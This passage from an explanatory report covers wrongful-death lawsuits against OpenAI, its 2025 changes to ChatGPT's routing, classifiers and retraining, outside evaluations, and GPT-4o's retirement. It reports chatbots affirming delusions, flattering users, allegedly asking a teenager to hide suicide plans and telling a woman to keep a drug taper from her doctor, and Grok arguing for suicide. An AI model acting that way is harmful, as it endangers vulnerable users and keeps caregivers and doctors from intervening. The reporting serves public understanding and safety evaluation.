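Causation is harder to prove, however. The lawyers must show that ChatGPT affected Soelberg's beliefs, that those beliefs led him to kill, and that OpenAI should have foreseen danger to people around a delusional user. Courts also often treat a deliberate killing by another person as breaking the chain of causation between a company's mistake and the victim's death. Replies that only agreed with his suspicions would be much weaker evidence than replies that named his mother as a threat.

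### What the plaintiffs must prove

A California court has since coordinated a number of these cases into a single proceeding, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work*. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* in December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible.

The Raines' main claims are design defect, failure to warn and negligence. For each, they must show that OpenAI's fault was a substantial factor in Adam's death, though not necessarily the only one, so his earlier suicidal thoughts don't defeat the case by themselves. But if the jury believes he would have died at about the same time without ChatGPT, the claims should fail. If the jury finds both Adam and OpenAI at fault, it may reduce the damages.

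To win their design-defect claim, the family must first persuade the court that ChatGPT is a product. Judge Conway's ruling on Character.AI helps, but it came from a federal court in Florida and does not bind a California state court. The family must then show either that GPT-4o was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. They don't have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

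The argument for causation is strongest for the last exchanges. The alleged replies were specific, concerned the act itself and came only hours before the death, and ChatGPT could simply have refused. OpenAI can respond that similar information was available elsewhere, but a search engine would not have asked Adam to hide his plans. The argument is weaker for features such as memory, a human-like tone and constant availability. These may have made him dependent on ChatGPT over several months, or he may have used it more because his depression was getting worse.

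A manufacturer can be liable for failure to warn if it does not disclose dangers that it knew or could have known about and that ordinary users would not recognize. On the day the Raines sued, more than four months after Adam died, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. If the company knew this earlier, its silence is hard to defend.

It is less clear that a warning would have saved Adam. A teenager who had already seen many referrals to helplines would probably have ignored one more notice. The Raines argue, more plausibly, that a warning would have let them monitor his use, but only a warning that reached them could have done that, and a message inside his app would not have reached them.

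The negligence claim is about OpenAI's conduct. The Raines must show that the company owed users like Adam reasonable care, failed to provide it, and thereby contributed to his death. They allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch up to May 13, 2024, a day before a Google event, and that this cut months of planned safety testing to a week.

To connect a rushed launch to Adam Raine's death 11 months later, the plaintiffs need to show that better testing would have found the fault. Their best evidence comes from tests that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. On prompts seeking self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% for safety in single-message tests but 73.5% in multi-message conversations. This suggests that longer tests would have exposed the problem, although OpenAI would still have had to fix it in time to protect Adam.

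The internal warnings about the sycophantic April 2025 update are less useful to the Raines, because OpenAI began releasing the update nearly two weeks after Adam died. It did not directly affect Brooks's conversation either, but he can use the episode to show that OpenAI already knew about sycophancy.

The families of people who died by suicide face another obstacle. Courts have traditionally, though not always, treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation. The Raines can argue that a company that trains its chatbot to respond to suicidal users can foresee that some of them will die.

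### What the plaintiffs asked for

The Raines seek damages for their own losses and for Adam's suffering before his death, punitive damages, and the return of his monthly ChatGPT Plus fees. They also want an injunction, a court order that would require OpenAI to:

- verify every user's age and require parental consent for minors;
- provide parental controls and tell parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts;
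- end conversations automatically when they turn to self-harm or suicide methods;
- refuse questions about methods in a way that users cannot circumvent;
- warn users about psychological dependence and stop marketing ChatGPT to minors without safety disclosures;
- accept quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

Notifying parents would have addressed the most obvious gap in Adam's case, since his family learned of the conversations only by searching his devices after he died. Unlike Character.AI's Parental Insights, the proposed system would not depend on a child turning it on. Age verification alone would have made less difference for him. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's memory already recorded that he was 16, so OpenAI had the information and failed to use it.

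Automatic endings are harder to judge because they would have stopped the replies that the Raines consider most harmful, but would also cut off a frightened person who had told nobody else. In a September 2025 open letter that the Raines cite, a group of clinicians recommended that when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT should immediately say that it is not human and cannot provide the support needed, and direct the user to someone they trust or a crisis line. That would move the person toward help without requiring the software to end the chat. A refusal or an ending also works only when the system recognizes the danger, and according to the family's figures, the system gave Adam's last photograph a score of zero.

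These measures would all patch or restrict ChatGPT while leaving it in service. The amended complaint criticizes OpenAI for not having "withdrawn GPT-4o from public use," but its formal list of requests does not include a withdrawal. It comes closest to seeking one in a passage that calls for deleting models, training data and other material built from conversations with Adam and other minors without appropriate safeguards, but the final list omits this request too. The request also concerns how OpenAI obtained its data, so the company could comply by training a replacement on other conversations, even if the new model behaved the same way.

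The legal theory favors patches over withdrawal. Pointing to a safer design that the company could have used helps plaintiffs show that a product's design is defective, and the Raines point to the refusals that OpenAI already applied to requests for copyrighted material. Their argument that a similar refusal rule would have saved Adam weakens the case for withdrawing the model entirely.

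## Changes to ChatGPT's models and classifiers, August to October 2025

OpenAI started changing ChatGPT before the first family sued. Between August 4 and October 3, 2025, it kept the chatbot in service while adding break reminders, beginning to send sensitive messages to different models, and retraining the default model.

### Break reminders and an admission about long conversations

The first change was a reminder to take breaks during long sessions. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published on August 4, shows a pop-up that asks whether this is a good time for a break and has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful." OpenAI said it would keep adjusting the timing so that the reminders felt natural.

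Allan Brooks would have seen this pop-up often, but he believed he had made a historic discovery, which gave him a strong reason to keep chatting. Like Character.AI's hourly notice, the pop-up depends on the length of a session, not its content.

In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had, in rare instances, failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It also planned to have ChatGPT help users think through decisions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, instead of giving them a direct answer.

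On August 26, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI made a more serious admission in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It had learned that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. Since early 2023, the company had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. The models also referred suicidal users to a crisis line, and classifiers blocked replies that broke the rules. But over a long exchange, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, then give a forbidden answer many messages later.

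The post includes no technical explanation. A likely one is that accumulated context, as in Brooks's case, can outweigh behavior the model learned mostly from shorter examples.

OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how severe a message was and let through replies they should have blocked, and it was adjusting their thresholds in response. If a classifier scores replies from 0 to 1 and blocks those above 0.8, for example, lowering the threshold to 0.6 will block more dangerous replies but also more harmless ones. No usable threshold would catch dangerous content that scores zero, as the Raines say Adam's last photograph did for self-harm.

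The safeguards had also concentrated on suicide and self-harm. As an example of another danger, OpenAI described a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says he can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might not recognize the danger, or might treat the claim as play and reinforce it by asking questions. The company promised an update to GPT-5 that would bring such a user back to reality and tell him to rest.

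A small team of human reviewers examined the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others. The team could ban these users or, if the threat was imminent, contact the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

### Safety routing

Redirecting messages to an existing model is much quicker than retraining one. On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, such as GPT-5 Thinking, which works through a problem before it answers. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to manipulate.

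The router would override the user's choice of model when the system detected signs of acute distress. This mattered because paying users could still select GPT-4o.

Testing began that month. Nick Turley said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system switched models only temporarily and for individual messages. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics," which is much broader than acute distress. The Decoder reported on a technical review by a user called Lex, who found that ChatGPT often switched to a stricter model when users sent harmless emotional or personal messages or asked about its persona or awareness. Lex had no access to OpenAI's settings, but other users reported similar results. Some found the switching patronizing and objected that the company did not tell them when it happened.

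Because the router works message by message, it is poorly suited to detecting harm that builds slowly. Most of Brooks's messages were about mathematics, so a router that detects distress would probably have kept sending them to GPT-4o until after his belief had collapsed.

On October 3, OpenAI changed where ChatGPT routed sensitive messages. ChatGPT would now send those from other non-reasoning models to a newly retrained GPT-5 Instant. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the retrained model handled these messages as well as GPT-5 Thinking and answered faster. ChatGPT's safety in these conversations therefore depended heavily on how well the retraining had worked.

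### How OpenAI retrained GPT-5

The October update followed OpenAI's usual five steps, from defining the harm to measuring the result.

For the first step, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the signs of a sensitive conversation along with good and bad replies. They cover psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The guide to emotional reliance has to distinguish ordinary use from harmful attachment. For example, a widower's evening chats with ChatGPT would be ordinary use if he still met his friends, but harmful attachment if he gave them up because he preferred the chatbot.

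OpenAI then looked for these problems in real conversations and in purpose-built tests. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors from a network of nearly 300 clinicians contributed to the work. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, while others rated answers from different models or advised on the overall approach. OpenAI used the guides to train the model and to track its performance.

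In one published example of the intended behavior, a user writes that aircraft are hovering over his house, stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. The model replies that it takes his fear seriously, then states plainly that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts. It offers a breathing exercise, suggests talking to a professional or a trusted person, provides a crisis number, and invites him to keep talking.

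This is far safer than telling a frightened man that he has discovered a plot, but it is less certain to help him. As Mehta and colleagues noted, contradicting a delusion directly often fails, and a person in this state might conclude that the chatbot is part of the plot.

On October 27, OpenAI published its results and revised the Model Spec. It extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and added a section on real-world ties to discourage language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

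### Three ways of measuring the improvement

OpenAI reported that bad answers had become 65% to 80% less common, a range based only on its estimate from real traffic. Its other two measures used difficult test conversations, scored by automated graders in one case and by clinicians in the other.

| Measure | Earlier model | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
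| Fall in noncompliant answers in real use | GPT-5 of August 15 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Compliance score on hard tests | GPT-5 of August 15 | From 27% to 92% | From 77% to 91% | From 50% to 97% |
| Fall in undesired answers, judged by clinicians | GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

In the first row, a noncompliant answer is one that does not fully meet the standard in OpenAI's guides. The estimate covers real conversations, most of which are easier than the tests. For suicide and self-harm, the estimate also includes the effect of other safeguards the company introduced alongside the new model.

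Each test contained more than 1,000 conversations, which OpenAI had chosen because they were likely to produce bad answers. The August model's 27% score in the second row therefore doesn't show how often it mishandled ordinary conversations about psychosis. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that language models graded each answer against company policy.

For the third row, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers. OpenAI published only the relative change, a 39% fall in how often clinicians objected to answers about psychosis and mania. If they had objected to half of GPT-4o's answers, they would still have objected to about 30% of the new model's.

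The clinicians found noticeably less improvement than the other evaluations did. In August, OpenAI said that GPT-5 gave bad answers in mental health emergencies at least 25% less often than GPT-4o. If the rate fell another 65% in October, the total reduction from GPT-4o would be about 74%, nearly twice what the clinicians found. The conversations and graders differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can improve more by OpenAI's standard than by a doctor's.

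Disagreement among the clinicians is another possible explanation. They gave an answer the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random between two equally likely verdicts. Such disagreement makes good and bad models look more alike, so the true improvement could be larger than 39%.

In response to the weakness it had admitted in August, OpenAI also built a new set of long conversations, again choosing ones that were likely to go wrong. It estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable on them.

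The retraining appears to have had few side effects. On a test of factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. Scores in most other safety categories improved, though the score for extremism dropped by less than one percentage point.

### How many users, and how many false alarms

OpenAI also estimated for the first time how many people have such conversations. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

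ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimates correspond to 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning, and 1.2 million with signs of unusual attachment. Because the groups overlap, the total is less than 3 million.

These numbers are based on signs in conversations and don't measure diagnoses or harm caused by ChatGPT. But they show how many people a small change in the model can affect. If the August model gave a harmful answer to one in 20 of the users with signs of psychosis or mania, that would be 28,000 people a week.

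The estimates also make it possible to work out how a classifier might perform on such rare cases. Suppose it has a recall of 90% for signs of psychosis or mania and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly ignores 99 of every 100 people who show none. Among 100,000 users:

- 70 people show signs, and the classifier flags 63 of them.
- 99,930 people do not, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, or about 999.
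- Of the 1,062 people flagged, 63 are true cases, which is about 6%.

Across 800 million users, this classifier would flag about 8.5 million people a week. If each review took five minutes, OpenAI would need nearly 18,000 full-time reviewers, who would spend 94% of their time on false alarms. The company would also miss 56,000 true cases.

If the classifier's specificity rose to 99.9%, about 39% of flagged users would be true cases, and at 99.99%, about 86% would be. That level is hard to reach because novelists, medical students and worried relatives use much the same words as people in danger.

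The problem is worse for the safety router, which handles individual messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the same recall and specificity, fewer than one in 100 flagged messages would be a true case. This may be one reason users saw so many harmless messages redirected, in addition to the broad trigger Turley described. The main effect of each such error is a stiffer answer.

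False alarms also make the prevalence estimates uncertain. If OpenAI counted every user this hypothetical classifier flagged, it would estimate that 1.06% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, about 15 times the true figure. Its real method must either produce far fewer false alarms or correct for its errors. The company published no error rates with its estimates, and warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

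### What the company's figures leave open

OpenAI wrote the standard, built the tests, supplied the graders and chose which results to publish, so the reported improvement could exceed the real one in several ways. This doesn't make the figures false, and few outsiders could have measured real ChatGPT traffic.

The hard tests focused on situations that OpenAI's existing models handled badly. A model trained to fix those faults should do much better on such a test, even if it has new faults that the test does not cover. OpenAI also created the tests for mental health and emotional reliance after it released the August model, so part of that model's low score on them may reflect a standard it was not trained to meet.

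Outsiders can't easily check how demanding the tests are. Willison complained that OpenAI described them with "vanishingly little detail" beyond category names such as "mental health" and "emotional reliance." The automated grader is also a concern, because if it gives higher scores to answers with a certain structure, such as sympathy followed by a hotline number, training may teach the model that structure without making its answers more useful.

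All three measures assess ChatGPT's answers, and their largest omission is what happened to the people who received them. OpenAI did not report whether fewer users became delusional or attempted suicide, or whether users sought care sooner. A compliant answer would count as a success whether the user then closed the app and called a relative or rephrased the question in a new chat.

On November 12, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the new model scored slightly worse than the October version on the tests for mental health and emotional reliance, but better than the August one.

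OpenAI also ran A/B tests of GPT-5.1 Instant before the launch. They suggested that the model was slightly better on mental health, worse on emotional reliance and unchanged on suicide. The results were very uncertain because bad answers are rare and few users take part in such tests. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it would keep measuring. Unlike the sycophantic GPT-4o update that April, this model had been tested for the relevant faults, and OpenAI published the unfavorable results.

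### Outside tests in late 2025

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an independent campaign group, gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about subjects such as suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 and GPT-4o to 52, The Guardian reported on October 15 (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show*).

A difference of 11 answers is modest, and either model might do better or worse on a second run. The article covers the GPT-5 launched in August, so it is probably weak evidence about the October update. Still, its result conflicts with OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was already safer than GPT-4o at launch. Both could be right if GPT-5 responded better than GPT-4o to users in an emergency but worse to blunt requests for harmful material.

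Soon afterward, psychologists at King's College London and the Association of Clinical Psychologists UK examined the free version of ChatGPT-5. They found that it gave troubling and sometimes dangerous advice to people expressing delusions or suicidal thoughts, according to eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025). The OECD's *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that the chatbot affirmed delusions and failed to recognize risky situations.

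These results appeared on November 30, nearly two months after the update. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist played the patients, so the conversations were probably more realistic than a list of prompts. Role-play can show that dangerous answers still occurred, but not how often. The results are also compatible with OpenAI's figures, since 92% compliance on hard conversations means 8% failed.

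### Results for the models of 2026

OpenAI retired GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026 and the GPT-5.1 models in March. Evidence about the October update is therefore of little use for judging what users have received since then, and researchers have had to repeat their tests on each new model.

Several tests found that models had become better at responding to explicit danger. In an April 2026 preprint, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested five leading models on a simulated user with symptoms of psychosis. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* reports that GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude recognized the warning signs, and that GPT-5.2 refused to draft a letter based on the user's delusion. xAI's Grok argued in favor of suicide. One of the researchers told 404 Media that OpenAI and Anthropic had put real effort into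 the problem, but that pressure to release new models quickly left some companies little time for safety work.

The Seattle company Mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role-played conversations about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. It tested six models and found that GPT-5.2 consistently avoided harmful replies, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). All six did worse on eating disorders, where users may present a dangerous diet as fitness or discipline. Mpathic has a conflict of interest because leading AI companies pay it to help improve their models.

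Long conversations also seem to have remained difficult, based on OpenAI's figures from May 2026. The company reported that training its models to use earlier warning signs when interpreting later requests improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. If that means the share of safe responses rose by half, it must have started at two-thirds or lower, since it cannot exceed 100%. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had reported more than 95% reliability on a different set of long conversations. The newer test was evidently harder, so a score of 95% on one set of long conversations is weak evidence of safety on another.

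The company separately tested the notes that carry warning signs from one chat to the next. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with the notes and without them, which suggests that this patch has little downside for most people.

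In the largest outside test, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behavior, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and gave Transluce anonymized patterns to make the simulated users more lifelike. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported on August 31 that leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions.

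Most models still helped too readily with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Many replies urged the user to seek support but also supplied the note. A test that only checks for a hotline number would pass such a reply.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts, mostly of about 20 messages, from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions. Each model received a conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

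In the original logs, which came mostly from GPT-4o, 86% of the chatbot replies showed the delusional behaviors the researchers were studying. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, 50% of its replies did. The researchers had deliberately chosen excerpts in which the chatbot behaved badly, so a second run was likely to look better even without retraining. The 50% is therefore the fair baseline for newer models, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.6%. It also facilitated harm in fewer than 1% of the relevant replies, compared with 6.7% for GPT-4o.

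This is the best independent evidence that OpenAI's newer models are safer than GPT-4o for people who are already deep in a delusion. But GPT-4o was itself a step backward from the older GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 32%. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made no clear difference, which supports OpenAI's decision to stop relying on reasoning models for sensitive messages.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its models did worse in long conversations, and the problem was still measurable a year later. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, the rate at which the models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. They ran the models through the API, without ChatGPT's router or its notes from earlier chats, so the app may do better.

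## GPT-4o removed, restored and retired, August 2025 to April 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it within days because users protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, before *DelusionEval* showed how much worse GPT-4o handled delusions than its successors. The retirement is the closest OpenAI has come to withdrawing a popular model because of harm, though the company never gave harm as a reason.

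### The first removal

OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from consumer ChatGPT accounts when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. It gave no notice period (Willison, 2025), and old conversations with GPT-4o reopened in GPT-5. A Reddit user whose post received 10,000 upvotes called the change a "bait-and-switch" and said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

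Around noon Pacific time the next day, Altman wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, and that OpenAI would decide how long to support it by watching how much they used it. By August 12, it was back in the menu for every paid plan, while free users had to stay with GPT-5. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

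Altman conceded that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. But three days before launching GPT-5, the company had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize delusion or emotional dependency. Altman told The Verge that less than 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT, as Duffy (2025) reported in *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on his suicide*. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, so even 0.5% would be 3.5 million people. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for subscribers, which kept it from most users but probably not from those most attached to it.

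### Why users objected

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #Keep4o on X between August 6 and 14. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and some did both. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. Another wrote of a companion named Rui that "he's not Rui" without GPT-4o.

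Posts that complained about losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to argue in terms of users' rights (27.7% versus 14.9%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. This suggests that the sudden, compulsory switch caused some of the anger by itself, and that OpenAI could have reduced it with more notice. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general.

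*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a much larger set of 61,846 #keep4o posts, written in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. An AI model sorted the posts by topic and stated reason. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 28% said that no other model was an adequate replacement. Only 2% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives.

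Lai suggests that users lack interest in alternatives because they believe a companion such as Rui exists only in GPT-4o. If they saw it as a set of memories and instructions, they could try to recreate it elsewhere. Instead, they have little choice but to press OpenAI to keep the model.

Attachment of this kind makes a harmful model harder to withdraw, because users may fight to keep a model trained to please them, including some users it is harming. VentureBeat reported that an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon made this argument in November 2025. He called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and said he hoped it would die soon, then apologized for the wording but stood by the reasoning.

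Users' loyalty alone doesn't show that a model is harmful, since patients would also protest the withdrawal of a drug that was helping them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told The Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. As with many accounts of harm, nobody can check what would have happened without the model.

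*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of GPT models, disputes the common complaint that GPT-4o's successors had lost their empathy. It suggests that users protested out of grief, not a rational judgment about lost capabilities. That may describe many of the posts about companions, but it fits poorly with users who had built their work around GPT-4o and found its replacement less creative.

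### The retirement of February 2026

In October 2025, questions about GPT-4o dominated a livestreamed question-and-answer session with Altman. He said that some users "really love" the model and that it "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want." The Decoder reported that he promised to keep it available to paying adults.

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. This gave subscribers 15 days to prepare, although Altman had promised plenty of notice.

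In the announcement, OpenAI gave two main reasons for retiring GPT-4o. It said it had used feedback about the model to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust traits such as warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used. OpenAI did not mention delusions, suicides or lawsuits in the announcement, and it promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses" in newer models.

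The group was larger than the 0.1% figure suggests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated it at about 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users. The Decoder thought it could be hundreds of thousands. OpenAI did not give the total it used to calculate the share, but that total seems to include free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. If 5% of users were paying, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option.

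More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o, according to Small (2026), in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o until April 3 in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up with their own instructions, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. For everyone else, old conversations would continue with a newer model. ChatGPT's voice and image features did not change because they ran on related but separate models.

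### What happened to attached users

After the retirement, one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry, according to Small. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that healthy users might cope well but others could grieve as they would for a friend. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist who has an AI companion, feared the shutdown could lead to suicides.

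Research on companion apps supports the prediction that users would grieve. Lai discusses Jaime Banks's study of people who lost their companions when the app Soulmate shut down. Some thought of the loss as a deletion and others as a death, and some tried to recreate the companion on another service. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users reacted as if their companions had died.

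These studies describe how people experienced the loss but don't show how often it caused lasting harm. #Keep4o posts can't show this either, because people who recovered quickly had less reason to post, and anyone who became seriously ill may have stopped posting. OpenAI could have measured the effect by retiring GPT-4o for randomly chosen groups of subscribers a few weeks apart and, with their consent, comparing the groups' sleep, symptoms and use of crisis services. It would also have learned whether some people got better without the model.

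### Which versions remained in the API

Reports about GPT-4o's end often conflict because OpenAI offered several versions through its API and retired them separately. In February 2026, it retired only chatgpt-4o-latest, the version that had given developers the GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI had announced that retirement in November, and its later list of shutdowns covers the last two versions. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, however, says that API access to GPT-4o ended in February 2026.

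| GPT-4o version in OpenAI's API | Notice | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 |
| Version of May 13, 2024 | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 |
| Versions of August 6 and November 20, 2024 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 |

VentureBeat gave February 16 as the end date for chatgpt-4o-latest, a day before the date in OpenAI's record. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service and sets its own end dates. Microsoft Learn, its documentation site, lists March 31 or October 1, 2026, for GPT-4o, depending on the type of service. The table covers only OpenAI's API.

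Some users tried to keep their companions by connecting to the API themselves. According to Wu, OpenAI never released a permanent copy of the GPT-4o that ChatGPT used in 2025. When chatgpt-4o-latest ended, four days after ChatGPT retired GPT-4o, the newest version these users could reach was from November 2024. That version lacked the spring 2025 updates, so it could well have behaved differently from the companion they knew.

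### The Wan family's lawsuit

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died on or about February 12, 2026, the day before OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Her parents, Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on October 27. They allege negligence, defective design and the unlicensed practice of medicine, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

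Wan took lamotrigine to prevent epileptic seizures. After learning that she would lose her job at Amazon, she worried that the drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her in interviews. In January she asked ChatGPT about taking less of it. The lawsuit alleges that GPT-4o wrote a schedule for stopping the drug in about 25 days, without a doctor's involvement. According to NewsX's *ChatGPT Advised Woman To Stop Taking Medication, She Died*, the family says that the target date moved closer in early February, after OpenAI had announced GPT-4o's retirement.

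The family also alleges that ChatGPT told her not to mention the plan at a medical appointment and praised her for declining a blood test that could have revealed it. As her dose fell, she described confusion and periods of lost time. According to IBTimes UK's *'Don't Tell Your Doctor'*, ChatGPT allegedly told her these were signs that her brain was adjusting and that she had "absolutely no need to worry."

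The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT and found she expressed concern about the reduction at least 158 times, according to Business Standard's *Chinese parents sue OpenAI over daughter's death linked to ChatGPT advice*. ChatGPT only occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, as Cox Media Group's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) noted. Her neurologist told the Times he would not have advised her to stop a drug that was working.

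The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. This can also happen to people who take their medication, so the finding does not by itself show that the taper killed her. But according to the complaint, her lamotrigine level was about a fifth of the minimum of the usual therapeutic range, which supports the family's account.

OpenAI called her death "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said she had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. It said newer models were better at recognizing situations that might need urgent attention, and that ChatGPT was not a substitute for medical care. The company gave a similar answer in a case about an accidental overdose, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*.

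The retirement is relevant to whether future users are safe, but not to whether GPT-4o was defective when Wan used it. It also doesn't give every plaintiff what they want. Legal Reader's *Family Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Death* reports that the family in the overdose case has asked for GPT-4o to be permanently destroyed. Wan's parents want ChatGPT to stop giving medical advice altogether.

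If the allegations are accurate, the case also shows a gap in the 2025 patches. Both the retraining and the safety router focused on mental health and emotional topics. A calm question about the next day's dose would probably not have triggered the router, even though each reduction increased the danger.

### Safety concerns or ordinary turnover

The evidence that safety played a part in GPT-4o's retirement comes mainly from a Wall Street Journal report. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models. OODA Loop's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved* summarizes the same report as saying that this was part of the reason for the retirement. Altman's October remark shows he too associated the model with harm. OpenAI also had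 a legal reason to leave safety out of its announcement, since several wrongful-death lawsuits named GPT-4o and the plaintiffs' lawyers would have quoted any admission that it was dangerous.

There is also good evidence that GPT-4o's retirement was ordinary turnover. OpenAI retired GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and two smaller models from ChatGPT on the same day, and it retired GPT-5.1 Instant in March, four months after launch. GPT-4o had lasted 641 days in ChatGPT. OpenAI also let organizations keep GPT-4o for seven more weeks and left versions of it in the API for another 11 months. That would be strange if the company thought the model was unsafe for everyone, but it would make more sense if the company thought the danger came mainly from long personal conversations in the ChatGPT app.

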